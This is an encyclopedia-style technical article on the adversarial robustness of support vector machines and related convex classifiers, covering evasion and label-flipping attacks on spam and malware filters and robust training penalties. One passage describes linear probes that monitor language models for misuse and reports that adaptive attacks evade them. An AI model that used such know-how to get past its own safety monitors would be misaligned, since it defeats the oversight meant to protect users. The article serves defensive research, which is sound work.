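# Adversarial robustness of support vector machines and other convex classifiers

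## Margin classifiers and the attacks they face

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs or training data. Researchers can study it with unusual precision in support vector machines (SVMs), logistic regression and kernel machines. Training these models means solving a convex optimisation problem, one whose best solution a computer can reliably find, and a designer can often include the attack in that problem. The same models have long been used to filter spam and detect malicious software, so people who profit from their errors have been attacking them for more than twenty years.

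### Scores, margins and losses

A linear classifier describes each input as a list of numbers x, its features, and computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b

Here w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and b is a constant offset. The sign of the score gives the predicted label, such as +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Inputs with a score of zero form a flat boundary between the two classes. The score times the true label, y f(x), is positive when the prediction is right, and dividing it by the length of w gives the input's distance from the boundary. An SVM is the linear classifier whose boundary has the greatest distance, or margin, from the nearest training points on either side.

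Few real data sets separate cleanly, so training allows some points to violate the margin and adds a loss for each. The SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero only for points on the right side of the boundary with y f(x) of at least 1, and grows linearly as y f(x) falls below 1. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which has a similar shape but is smooth and never reaches zero.

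Suppose a toy spam filter gives "cheap" a weight of 1.5, "pills" 1.0 and "meeting" −1.2, with an offset of −0.5. A spam message containing "cheap" and "pills" scores 2.0, with a hinge loss of 0 and a logistic loss of 0.13. If the sender respells "cheap" so that the filter no longer recognises it, the score drops to 0.5. The filter still blocks the message, but the hinge loss is now 0.5 and the logistic loss 0.47. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to −0.7 and the message reaches the inbox, with losses of 1.7 and 1.10. Both losses rise before the prediction changes, which makes them useful to a designer who wants a safety margin.

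Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, write the SVM's training problem as

minimise over w and b:  ½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The sum runs over the training points. The term ½ w·w is the regulariser, which penalises large weights. Small weights mean a wide margin, because the planes on which the score equals +1 and −1 lie 2/‖w‖ apart, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The constant C controls how heavily the formula penalises training errors relative to large weights, so a smaller C favours a wider margin even if more points violate it. Replacing the hinge loss with the logistic loss gives regularised logistic regression.

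### Kernels, support vectors and convexity

The same solution has a second description, in terms of training points instead of features. At the optimum, w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where each training point i has a sample coefficient αᵢ between 0 and C. Substituting this into the score leaves only inner products xᵢ·x between the new input and the training points. A kernel machine replaces those products with another measure of similarity, the kernel k:

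f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ. With this kernel, the boundary can curve around clusters of points. Training finds the coefficients αᵢ by solving the dual problem of minimising ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0.

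Most of the coefficients are usually zero. The training points with nonzero coefficients are the support vectors, and they alone determine the classifier. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain how a point's coefficient reflects its position. A point with αᵢ = 0 lies safely beyond the margin, one with αᵢ strictly between 0 and C lies on the margin, and one with αᵢ = C violates it. (They call only the points on the margin "support vectors" and call the violators "error vectors", but "support vector" more commonly covers both.) A mislabeled point tends to lie far on the wrong side, so it tends to get the coefficient C, the most influence the training problem allows any single point.

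Convexity makes these models tractable. A function is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. The hinge loss, the logistic loss and the regulariser are all convex in w and b, and so is their sum. Any solution that no small step can improve is therefore a global optimum. Two people who train an SVM on the same data with the same C get the same weights, so a comparison between two defences does not depend on chance in the optimisation. Convexity also makes the dual exact, so solving for α and solving for w give the same classifier. More importantly for robustness, adversarial training of a linear classifier, which minimises the loss on the worst allowed change to each training input, is still a convex problem. For any fixed change δ, the loss at x + δ is convex in w, and the worst-case loss is the maximum of these convex functions over every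 δ the attacker may use, which is also convex. Computing the worst change is often simple for a linear score but generally hard for a kernel score, which can rise and fall many times as the input moves. In a deep network, the loss is not convex in the weights even without adversarial training.

### Evasion and label contamination

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at test time to make the trained classifier mislabel it, without changing the classifier itself. A spammer can remove evidence of spam by writing "che4p" for "cheap", an example from Biggio and colleagues, or add words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many added words this second method takes. They used half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users to train two filters, a logistic regression and a naive Bayes filter, which sets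 each word's weight separately from its frequency in spam and in legitimate mail. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed 30 extra words to get half of the blocked spam past either one. A spammer without that access, working from public collections of text, could do it with about 150 well-chosen words. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam.

The logistic regression filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same false-alarm rate, but its weights were more extreme. Its strongest indicator of legitimate mail supplied 63% of the change in score needed to disguise a typical blocked message, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek set the false-alarm rate at 10%, which is high for a mail filter, but they found the filters even more vulnerable at 5%.

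Label contamination happens earlier, during training. The attacker flips the labels of some training points and leaves their features unchanged. Many mail services retrain a shared filter on their users' reports, and Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker may hold an ordinary account on such a service. The attacker can then add wrong labels to the training data by marking spam as legitimate. In Xiao and colleagues' formal version, the attacker may flip at most L labels and picks the ones that do the most damage. Labels can also be wrong by accident, and the Hotmail data probably contained both deliberate and accidental errors.

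Label contamination is a form of poisoning, a wider class of attacks on training data in which the attacker may also insert new points with features they choose. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter unusable by controlling 1% of its training messages. SpamBayes is not an SVM, so the result is weak evidence about margin classifiers, but it shows that controlling a small share of the data can be enough.

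### What an attacker knows and may change

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. An attacker who knows all four has perfect knowledge, and testing against one gives the worst case. An attacker with limited knowledge can collect similar data, train a substitute classifier on it, and attack the substitute, hoping that the same inputs fool the real one.

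*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, first published in 2013, trained SVMs to detect malicious PDF files from counts of the keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal tends to corrupt the file. With the threshold set for 0.5% false alarms, 5 to 10 added keywords were almost always enough to get a malicious file past the linear SVM. Adding a given keyword changes a linear score by the same amount whatever the file already contains, so the attacker can add the most useful keyword until its count reaches the cap and then go on to the next. Attackers who had never seen the 500 training files, and who trained a substitute on only 100 others, succeeded nearly as often. Keeping the training data secret is therefore weak protection, at least where an attacker can gather files from a similar source.

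The application limits what an attacker can change. A spam message must still sell something, for example, and *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) restricts attacks on an Android malware detector to changes that leave the malicious code working. Researchers also assume limits on the attacker's effort, which they express as an attack budget. For label contamination, the budget is the number or share of labels the attacker can flip. For evasion, it is usually a cap on the size of the change to the features, which can be measured in several ways.

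Take an input with four features and the change (3, −4, 0, 0). Its 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values, 3 + 4 = 7. Its 2-norm is the ordinary length, √(9 + 16) = 5, and its infinity-norm is the largest absolute value, 4. One can also count the features that changed, here 2. The count is not a true norm, because doubling the change doubles the other three measures and leaves the count where it was. A second change, spread evenly, comes out differently:

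| Change to the input | 1-norm | 2-norm | Infinity-norm | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0, 0) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Of the two changes, a limit of 7 on the 1-norm, or of two changed features, allows only the concentrated one. A limit of 4 on the 2-norm, or of 2 on the infinity-norm, allows only the even one. Limits on the 1-norm or the number of changed features therefore suit sparse attacks, which alter a few features by a lot, such as changing a handful of words in an email. Limits on the 2-norm or infinity-norm suit dense attacks, such as adding faint noise to every pixel of an image. How far a change of a given size can move a linear score depends on the size of the weights, measured in the corresponding dual norm.

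Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attacks within a stated budget. With a budget of zero, it equals ordinary accuracy. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting it against a growing budget, because a classifier that is more accurate than another on clean data can become less accurate under stronger attacks. They also recommend that the simulated attack push each input as far across the boundary as the budget allows, rather than stop at the nearest error, since a designer could correct such errors by shifting the threshold slightly. These tests give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a more effective attack may exist. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within the budget changes the prediction.

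### From spam filters to deep networks and back

The formal study of these attacks began with spam. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled a game between a naive Bayes filter and a spammer who is penalized for each altered feature, in which each side knows the other's parameters. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called perfect knowledge unrealistic and gave efficient methods for reverse-engineering a linear classifier. By 2006 Barreno and colleagues were asking in general terms whether machine learning could be secure. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used gradients, which give the direction of steepest change, to find where one added training point would do the most harm. The PDF experiment of 2013 applied gradients to evasion, when some researchers expected curved boundaries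 to protect a classifier. Šrndić and Laskov had just reported that their most aggressive attack on an SVM with an RBF kernel succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious PDF files. That attack was suited to linear classifiers, as Biggio and Roli explain, and gradient attacks later evaded classifiers with curved boundaries too. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues published barely visible changes to images that fool deep networks, and most of the field turned its attention to such attacks. Biggio and Roli, who took part in much of the earlier work, complain that the newcomers rediscovered much of it, including the use of substitute classifiers.

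Linear classifiers stayed in use. Gmail's spam defence combined a large linear classifier with a deep network and a reputation system, according to *Attacks against machine learning: an overview* (2018). More recently, developers have attached linear classifiers to language models as probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Because the model produces those numbers anyway, a probe needs very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings shaped the misuse probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. The paper's best designs add small neural networks and are not purely linear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that check a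 model's answer for harmful content as the model writes it.

These probes face determined attackers and are far from secure. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes also make mistakes when no one is attacking them, flagging 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. The theory of robust linear classifiers only partly applies to probes, because it limits the change in the features. An attacker edits the text, and the language model may turn that edit into a large change in the features. Biggio and Roli describe the same problem in a robot's vision system that ran SVMs on the output of a deep network. When the changes to an image were large enough, though still far too small to make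 it look like another object, its features became indistinguishable from those of the wrong class. Changing the final classifier's weights cannot fix this, so the deep network itself has to change.

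## How a worst-case input change becomes a penalty on the weights

If an attacker replaces x with x + δ, a linear score changes from w·x + b to w·x + b + w·δ. The difference, w·δ, depends on the weights and on δ but not on x. A designer can therefore work out the worst δ by hand, substitute it into the training problem, and see what penalty on the weights results.

### The dual norm

Suppose the attacker may use any change δ whose size ‖δ‖, in a chosen norm, is at most ε. The attacker wants to make y f(x + δ) as small as possible. The dual norm of w is the most that a change of size 1 can move the score:

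‖w‖∗ = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

Doubling δ doubles w·δ, so a change of size ε can move the score by at most ε‖w‖∗. The attacker can also reverse the sign of any allowed change, which makes it as easy to push the score down as up. The worst case is therefore

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y f(x + δ) = y f(x) − ε‖w‖∗

The dual norm depends on the norm that limits the attack. Under a 1-norm limit of ε, moving feature j by one unit uses up one unit of the limit and moves the score by |wⱼ|, so the attacker does the most damage by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight. The damage is ε times that absolute weight, so the dual of the 1-norm is the infinity-norm. Under an infinity-norm limit, the attacker can move every feature by ε at once, each in the harmful direction. The damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual is the 1-norm. Under a 2-norm limit, the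 most harmful change is parallel to w and the damage is ε times the length of w, so the 2-norm is its own dual.

Two classifiers have four features and no offset. One has weights (3, 1, 1, 1) and the other has weights (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). Both give the input (1, 1, 1, 1), whose label is +1, a score of 6. An attacker with a 1-norm budget of 1 can lower the first classifier's score to 3 by setting the first feature to zero. The same budget can lower the second classifier's score only to 4.5, because all its weights are 1.5. The table gives the drop in score from a budget of 1 in each norm.

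| Norm that limits the attack | Best use of the budget | Matching penalty on w | Score lost by (3, 1, 1, 1) | Score lost by (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | All on the feature with the largest absolute weight | Infinity-norm | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2-norm | On every feature, in proportion to its weight | 2-norm | 3.46 | 3 |
| Infinity-norm | The full amount on every feature | 1-norm | 6 | 6 |

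Evening out the weights halves the damage from a sparse attack and helps slightly against a 2-norm attack. It doesn't help against an infinity-norm attack, which reduces the score to zero for any nonnegative weights that add up to 6. The penalty that defends against sparse attacks pushes weights towards equal size, as in the SVMs with infinity-norm regularisation covered in the next section, while the penalty that defends against dense attacks tends to set many weights to zero.

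The formula also provides a certificate that no attack with a budget below |f(x)|/‖w‖∗ can change the prediction on x. An attack with exactly that budget can bring the score to zero. For the input of four ones, that budget in the 1-norm is 2 for the uneven classifier and 4 for the even one. A tester can therefore compute the robust accuracy of a linear classifier without running any attacks. This accuracy is exact only if the attacker can make every change within the norm limit. If a spammer can add words but not remove them, the certificate still holds but may underestimate the classifier's robustness.

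### The penalty inside the hinge

The hinge and logistic losses never fall as y f(x) gets smaller, so the change that does most damage to the score also does most damage to the loss. The worst-case hinge loss has a closed form:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of max(0, 1 − y f(x + δ)) = max(0, 1 − y f(x) + ε‖w‖∗)

By the same reasoning, the worst-case logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y f(x) + ε‖w‖∗)). Adversarial training then minimises the sum of these losses over the training points. The attack enters this sum only through the term ε‖w‖∗, and the problem is still convex.

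With a 1-norm budget of 2, the two example classifiers have worst-case scores of 0 and 3. Their robust hinge losses are therefore 1 and 0, although both have an ordinary hinge loss of 0. Adversarial training can thus distinguish between two classifiers with the same loss on the clean input.

Because ε‖w‖∗ sits inside the hinge, it affects only training points with y f(x) below 1 + ε‖w‖∗. The other points add nothing to the objective. A point with y f(x) of 1 or less adds the full ε‖w‖∗ on top of its ordinary loss. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on how many points lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. If every point lies far enough on the right side, the penalty vanishes and the robust loss no longer pushes the weights to shrink.

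### A shared budget and the ordinary SVM

The ordinary SVM has its penalty outside the hinge loss, where it applies however well the classifier fits the data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, identified the attacker who matches this arrangement. This attacker has a single budget c to divide among all the training points, so the sizes of the changes must satisfy Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c. If no linear classifier separates the training data, then for every w and b

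max over Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) = c‖w‖∗ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

Robust training on the left and norm-penalised training on the right therefore have the same solutions.

The most the attacker can add to the total loss is c‖w‖∗. The attacker can always add this much because the data are not separable, so every choice of w and b misclassifies at least one training point. That point is already on the sloping part of the hinge, where each unit of lost score adds a unit of loss, so using the whole budget on it raises the total by c‖w‖∗. The attacker cannot add more because the hinge never slopes more steeply than 1. Changing point i by an amount cᵢ therefore raises its loss by at most cᵢ‖w‖∗, and these increases add up to at most c‖w‖∗ however the attacker divides the budget.

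The four-feature example shows why the data must not be separable. If the input of four ones were the only training point, a shared 1-norm budget of 1 would leave both classifiers with zero loss, because their worst-case scores of 3 and 4.5 are still above 1. The penalised objective would be 3 for the uneven classifier and 1.5 for the even one, so the penalty would exceed the loss the attacker can cause. If the data also include a misclassified point, the attacker can use the whole budget on that point and increase the loss by exactly 3 or 1.5.

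The theorem has a penalty of c‖w‖∗, while the usual SVM has ½ w·w. Xu and colleagues note that for a 2-norm attack, the two problems have the same solutions once the constants are adjusted. Comparing the conditions for an optimum gives c = ‖w‖/C, where w is the trained weight vector, so the shared budget c can be calculated from a trained SVM. The average budget per training point is often tiny. If an SVM trained on 1,000 points with C = 1 had produced the even classifier in the example, whose weight vector has length 3, the shared budget would be 3, or an average of 0.003 per point.

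The per-point budget of the previous subsection gives the attacker much more freedom than a shared budget, because every training point can change by ε at once. Covering every attack that a shared budget c allows takes a budget of c for each of the m points, or mc in total, so the penalty can be up to m times as large. Xu and colleagues consider this too conservative for ordinary noise, which is unlikely to push every point in the worst direction at once. They cite experiments by Trafalis and Gilbert in which norm-penalised classifiers often beat classifiers trained with per-point budgets when the disturbance was neutral noise.

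A spammer, however, can disguise every message, so the per-point budget is the better model for evasion attacks. The theorem does not show that an ordinary SVM withstands them. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) describes the theorem as if it applied to a budget for each point.

The equivalence is still useful for choosing a penalty. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training set in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the direction and size of the differences to pick the norm and the constant. They also use the equivalence to explain why rescaling features to similar variance often helps. A standard 2-norm penalty corresponds to disturbances of the same size in every direction, and rescaling brings the data closer to that case.

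### From training points to new inputs

Both kinds of budget concern changes to the training points, so neither guarantees anything about a new input, which may lie closer to the boundary than any training point of its class. Xu and colleagues prove a bound for unattacked test data from the same source as the training data. The expected error is at most the sum of the average hinge loss on the training set, c‖w‖₂, and a term that goes to zero as the training set grows. In the proof, they pair test points with training points that have the same label and lie within distance c, treating the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set.

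The pairing works only with an enormous amount of data. The proof divides the input space into cells with sides of c/√n, where n is the number of features, and requires more training points than cells. With 20 features that range from 0 to 1, and c = 1, there are 5²⁰ cells for each label, or about 190 trillion for both labels. SVMs work well with far less data, so the theorem does little to explain why they succeed on data sets of realistic size. Computing |f(x)|/‖w‖∗ on held-out inputs is a better way to measure how well a trained classifier resists evasion.

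### Lasso, ridge and the choice of budget

Statisticians penalised the weights of linear models long before anyone trained them against attackers. The two best-known methods come from regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂² to the average squared error, which shrinks all the weights. The lasso adds λ‖w‖₁, which also sets many of them to exactly zero. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared both with adversarial training under a per-point budget. The worst-case squared error is

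(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗)²

The worst-case squared error expands to the ordinary squared error plus ε²‖w‖∗² plus a cross term, 2ε‖w‖∗|y − w·x|. The cross term makes the penalty stronger where the model fits badly. For an infinity-norm attack, ‖w‖∗ is the 1-norm and the solutions resemble those of the lasso, while a 2-norm attack gives solutions like those of ridge regression. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features, the weights from infinity-norm training were almost indistinguishable from the lasso's as the strength of each penalty varied. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the match is exact under restrictive conditions, including centred features, positive outputs and small weights.

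Adversarial training differs more from ridge regression and the lasso when the budget is very large or very small. A large enough budget makes all the weights exactly zero, even with a 2-norm attack, whereas ridge regression only shrinks them towards zero. When there are more features than training points, many weight vectors can fit the data perfectly. Adversarial training then picks the one with the smallest dual norm, and it picks the same one for every budget up to a threshold that can be calculated in advance, so raising a very small budget may add no robustness. The lasso and ridge regression approach such a minimum-norm solution only as λ goes to zero. In simulations with 60 training points and 200 features, the training error fell abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold.

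Choosing the wrong norm can leave a classifier vulnerable. Ribeiro and colleagues found that solutions with a small 2-norm can become more vulnerable to infinity-norm attacks as the number of features grows. Equal weights are the worst case because their 1-norm is the 2-norm times the square root of the number of features. The four equal weights of 1.5 have a 2-norm of 3 and a 1-norm of 6. A hundred equal weights with the same 2-norm have a 1-norm of 30.

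The closed form also makes training faster. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) rewrites robust logistic regression with an extra variable t, which replaces ε‖w‖∗ inside the loss and must be at least as large. The loss is then smooth in w and t, and the sharp corners of the norm appear only in the constraint. Each iteration takes a gradient step, then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. After k steps, the bound on the algorithm's error is proportional to 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum, compared with 1/√k for the usual deep-learning procedure applied to the same problem. The method requires a smooth loss, such as the logistic or squared hinge loss, so it does not apply directly to the standard SVM.

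For regression, Ribeiro and colleagues solved a series of reweighted ridge problems instead. On the genomes of 504 lines of wheat, this took less than five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day. They also tested the models on seven smaller data sets, with an infinity-norm attack of size 0.2 on the test inputs. Adversarial training had a higher R² than the lasso on all seven, where an R² of 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always predicting the average. The scores were 0.18 against −0.37 on the abalone data, but only 0.64 against 0.61 on the diamonds data. The lasso was not a strong baseline, because cross-validation had tuned it for clean data. The test also did not include classifiers.

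The budget in these experiments came from a statistical rule. In theory, the best λ for the lasso is proportional to the noise level in the outputs, which is usually unknown. The corresponding threshold for infinity-norm adversarial training is a ratio with the noise in both numerator and denominator, so the noise level cancels. One can estimate this threshold by drawing random noise vectors e, computing ‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁ for each, where X is the table of training inputs, and taking the 95th percentile. On the wheat data, this default gave an R² of 0.35 on clean test data, close to the cross-validated lasso's 0.38.

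This rule aims at accurate predictions on clean data, and its budget shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n training points. For security, the budget has to come from what the attacker can do, which does not shrink as the defender collects more data. A budget set this way may still need tuning, since in the 2023 experiments the best training budget did not always equal the budget of the attack at test time. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025), which presents a kernel version of the method, also distinguishes a budget that improves prediction from one fixed by a threat.

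### Moving features and labels together

The attackers so far change only features. Wasserstein robust optimisation can also let them change labels. It treats the training set as a distribution with probability 1/n on each labelled point, and lets an adversary move probability to other feature-label pairs. Each move is measured by the amount of probability times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total needed to turn one into the other. Training minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the data.

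*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) sets up this problem for the SVM, with an infinite cost for changing a label. The worst-case expected hinge loss is then the average hinge loss plus ρ‖w‖∗, which is again a norm penalty outside the loss. This time the result holds even for separable data, because the adversary can move a small part of a point's probability a long way. With ρ = 1 and the 1-norm, the adversary can take 1% of the probability on the input of four ones and move it by 100 units. The uneven classifier's score at the new location is 6 − 300 = −294, which gives a hinge loss of 295 and adds 2.95 to the expected loss. Moving a smaller share further can bring the increase arbitrarily close to 3. Real features usually have limits, so this worst case may be impossible in practice.

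The shared and per-point budgets are the two extremes of a range. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, raise distances to a power p before averaging them, so a larger p penalizes long moves more heavily. They proved that the worst-case squared error equals that of an attacker who gives each training point i its own budget tᵢ, as long as the average of tᵢᵖ is at most εᵖ. As p goes to infinity, every point gets the same limit ε, as in ordinary adversarial training. With p = 2 and an infinity-norm attack, the method becomes the square-root lasso, a variant of the lasso that doesn't require knowing the noise level. At p = 1, only the average budget is limited, as in the SVM theorem, but the worst-case squared error is infinite. In simulations on clean data, the prediction error fell at the same rate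 for p = 2, 3, 6 and infinity.

To allow label changes, one gives them a finite price. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses a cost of this form, the norm of the feature change plus a constant κ if the label changes. Write h(z) = max(0, 1 − z) for the hinge loss. For a two-class SVM with unbounded features, the worst-case expected loss becomes

min over λ ≥ ‖w‖∗ of λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ max( h(yᵢ f(xᵢ)), h(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)) − λκ )

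Here λ is the loss that the formula adds for each unit of the adversary's budget, and κ is the amount of budget needed to flip a label. For each training point, the formula takes the larger of the ordinary loss and the loss with the label flipped minus λκ. When κ is very large, the flipped-label term is never the larger one, so λ falls to ‖w‖∗ and the formula adds only a norm penalty to the ordinary loss.

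Flipping the label of the point with four ones raises its hinge loss from 0 to 7 and uses κ of the budget. For the uneven classifier, moving features adds at most 3 to the loss per unit of budget, so flipping is more effective if κ is below 7/3, or about 2.3. For the even classifier, moving features adds at most 1.5 per unit, so flipping is more effective if κ is below about 4.7. A flip raises the loss most for points the classifier gets right with a high score, so a finite κ discourages very high scores as well as large weights.

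It is not obvious how much a wrong label should count relative to a respelled word, so the designer has to choose κ. A known error rate can help with the choice of ρ. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) points out that if labels are wrong with probability ξ, the true distribution lies within a distance 2ξ of the observed one at p = 1, since labels of +1 and −1 are 2 apart. An error rate of 5% would give ρ = 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The same ρ also allows changes to features, so training penalizes the weights to protect against those too, whether or not the classifier needs that protection.

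### Where convex losses fail

A defender wants to minimise adversarial error, the probability that an attacker within the budget can force a mistake. Doing this directly is computationally intractable in general, so training minimises a convex surrogate such as the robust hinge loss. A surrogate is calibrated if, at each possible input, bringing its expected value close to the minimum also brings the adversarial error close to its minimum. Bao and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated for the adversarial error of linear classifiers with weights of length 1. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) proved that convex losses that include the worst-case change, as the robust hinge loss does, are not calibrated either.

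When an input's label is uncertain, the robust hinge loss can be lowest for the classifier with the highest adversarial error. Suppose that inputs equal to (1, 1, 1, 1) have the label +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and that the attacker has a 1-norm budget of 1. The uneven classifier has a robust hinge loss of 0 on the positive inputs and 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 on the negative ones, for an average of 5. The even classifier averages 4.25. Setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of 1 on every input, and no linear classifier can have a lower average, because the average here is always at least 1 + ε‖w‖∗. But a score of zero lies on the boundary, where the attacker can always force an error, so the zero classifier has an adversarial error of 100%, compared with 50% for the other two.

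Bao and colleagues illustrated the effect with two clusters of points, after changing positive labels near the boundary to negative. Training with the hinge loss left 10.4% of the points within 0.1 of the learned boundary, where a small attack could change the prediction. Training with a shifted ramp loss, which is flat for badly misclassified points and therefore not convex, left only 1.2% that close. When the labels near the boundary were clean, the hinge loss came close to the lowest possible adversarial error.

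Their results on handwritten digits are less clear. They trained linear classifiers to tell 0 from each of the other nine digits, with an attack budget of 0.1. Averaged over the nine tasks, the adversarial error was 10.3% for the ramp loss, 11.4% for the hinge loss, 13.0% for the sigmoid loss (a smooth relative of the ramp) and 28.6% for the logistic loss. The sigmoid loss is calibrated, yet the hinge loss beat it on seven of the nine tasks. The ramp loss did best on average, but the experiment shifted it by 0.5, and under the paper's own condition it is calibrated at this budget only for shifts between 0.9 and 1.1. The experiment therefore gives little support for choosing a loss by its calibration. The theory also assumes that inputs lie within a distance 1 of the origin and that the weights have length 1, so scores never exceed 1 and the hinge loss never reaches its flat part. An ordinary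 SVM has no such restriction, and the proof by Awasthi and colleagues for worst-case losses does not depend on it.

Giving up convexity does not solve the problem in general. Awasthi and colleagues constructed a distribution in which label errors are more common on one side of the best boundary than on the other. For such data, minimising any continuous loss of the score can lead to a linear classifier far from the best one. This disproved a claim by Bao and colleagues that minimising a calibrated loss would also minimise the adversarial error over a whole distribution, a property known as consistency. They withdrew the claim in a corrigendum.

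Convex losses can still work when labels are clear enough. In the corrigendum, Bao and colleagues prove that, for weights of length 1, the hinge loss is calibrated if the probability of the more likely label exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount at every input. The logistic loss needs a larger gap. At a budget of 0.1, the probability must be above about 52.5%. If the true labels are certain, flipping 5% of them at random does not break this condition, because every input still has its correct label 95% of the time, but an attacker can break it by concentrating the same number of flips on a few kinds of input.

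## Limiting the largest feature weight

A linear spam filter gives its largest weights to the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail in the training data. Spammers can often guess those words, and changing a few of them may remove most of the evidence that a message is spam. If the weights are more even, a spammer has to change more words. Researchers evened out the weights by trial and error for some years before they connected the idea to a penalty on the largest weight.

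### Early methods for evening out weights

Globerson and Roweis (2006) wrote that a common way to make classifiers robust is to use regularisation that spreads weight between features, but they considered this too generic. *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) proposed several methods aimed at spam filters. One of them, averaging, trains several linear classifiers on the same messages, leaving out a random part of the vocabulary for each, and averages their weights. A classifier trained without the word "cheap" gives larger weights to weaker words such as "pills". The average is itself a single linear classifier, so checking a message takes no longer than before.

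Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) pointed out in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* that averaging is very similar to the random subspace method, an established way to combine classifiers. They compared the random subspace method with bagging, which trains each classifier on all the words but only a random sample of the messages. They trained SVMs and logistic regression on 20,000 emails with 20,000 word features and tested them on the next 20,000 emails. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail wrongly blocked. They counted only the part of the curve with at most 10% false positives, so a perfect filter scores 0.1.

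Without an attack, every classifier scored above 0.099. An attacker who knew the weights could reduce logistic regression's score to 0.08 by changing fewer than 20 words per message. An attacker with a rough idea of the weights needed more than 60 changes, and one who chose words at random needed more than 400. Bagging made the weights more uniform and both classifiers more robust against the attacker who knew them. Random subspaces helped logistic regression slightly but never helped the SVM against that attacker, even when they made its weights slightly more uniform.

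The same team also tested SpamAssassin, a widely used filter that adds up the weights of several hundred yes-or-no tests. Its developers adjust the weights by hand because they do not trust learned weights. On an evenness scale from 0 to 1, the hand-tuned weights scored 0.60, compared with 0.20 for logistic regression and 0.15 for an SVM. The hand-tuned weights were slightly less accurate without an attack, at 0.0974 against about 0.098, but did much better against an attacker who knew them. Some random subspace ensembles matched them under strong attacks. But the learned weights did about as well as the hand-tuned ones against an attacker with only a rough idea of the weights, and better against random changes. Even weights therefore seem to help mainly when the attacker knows which features matter most.

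### The infinity-norm SVM as a linear program

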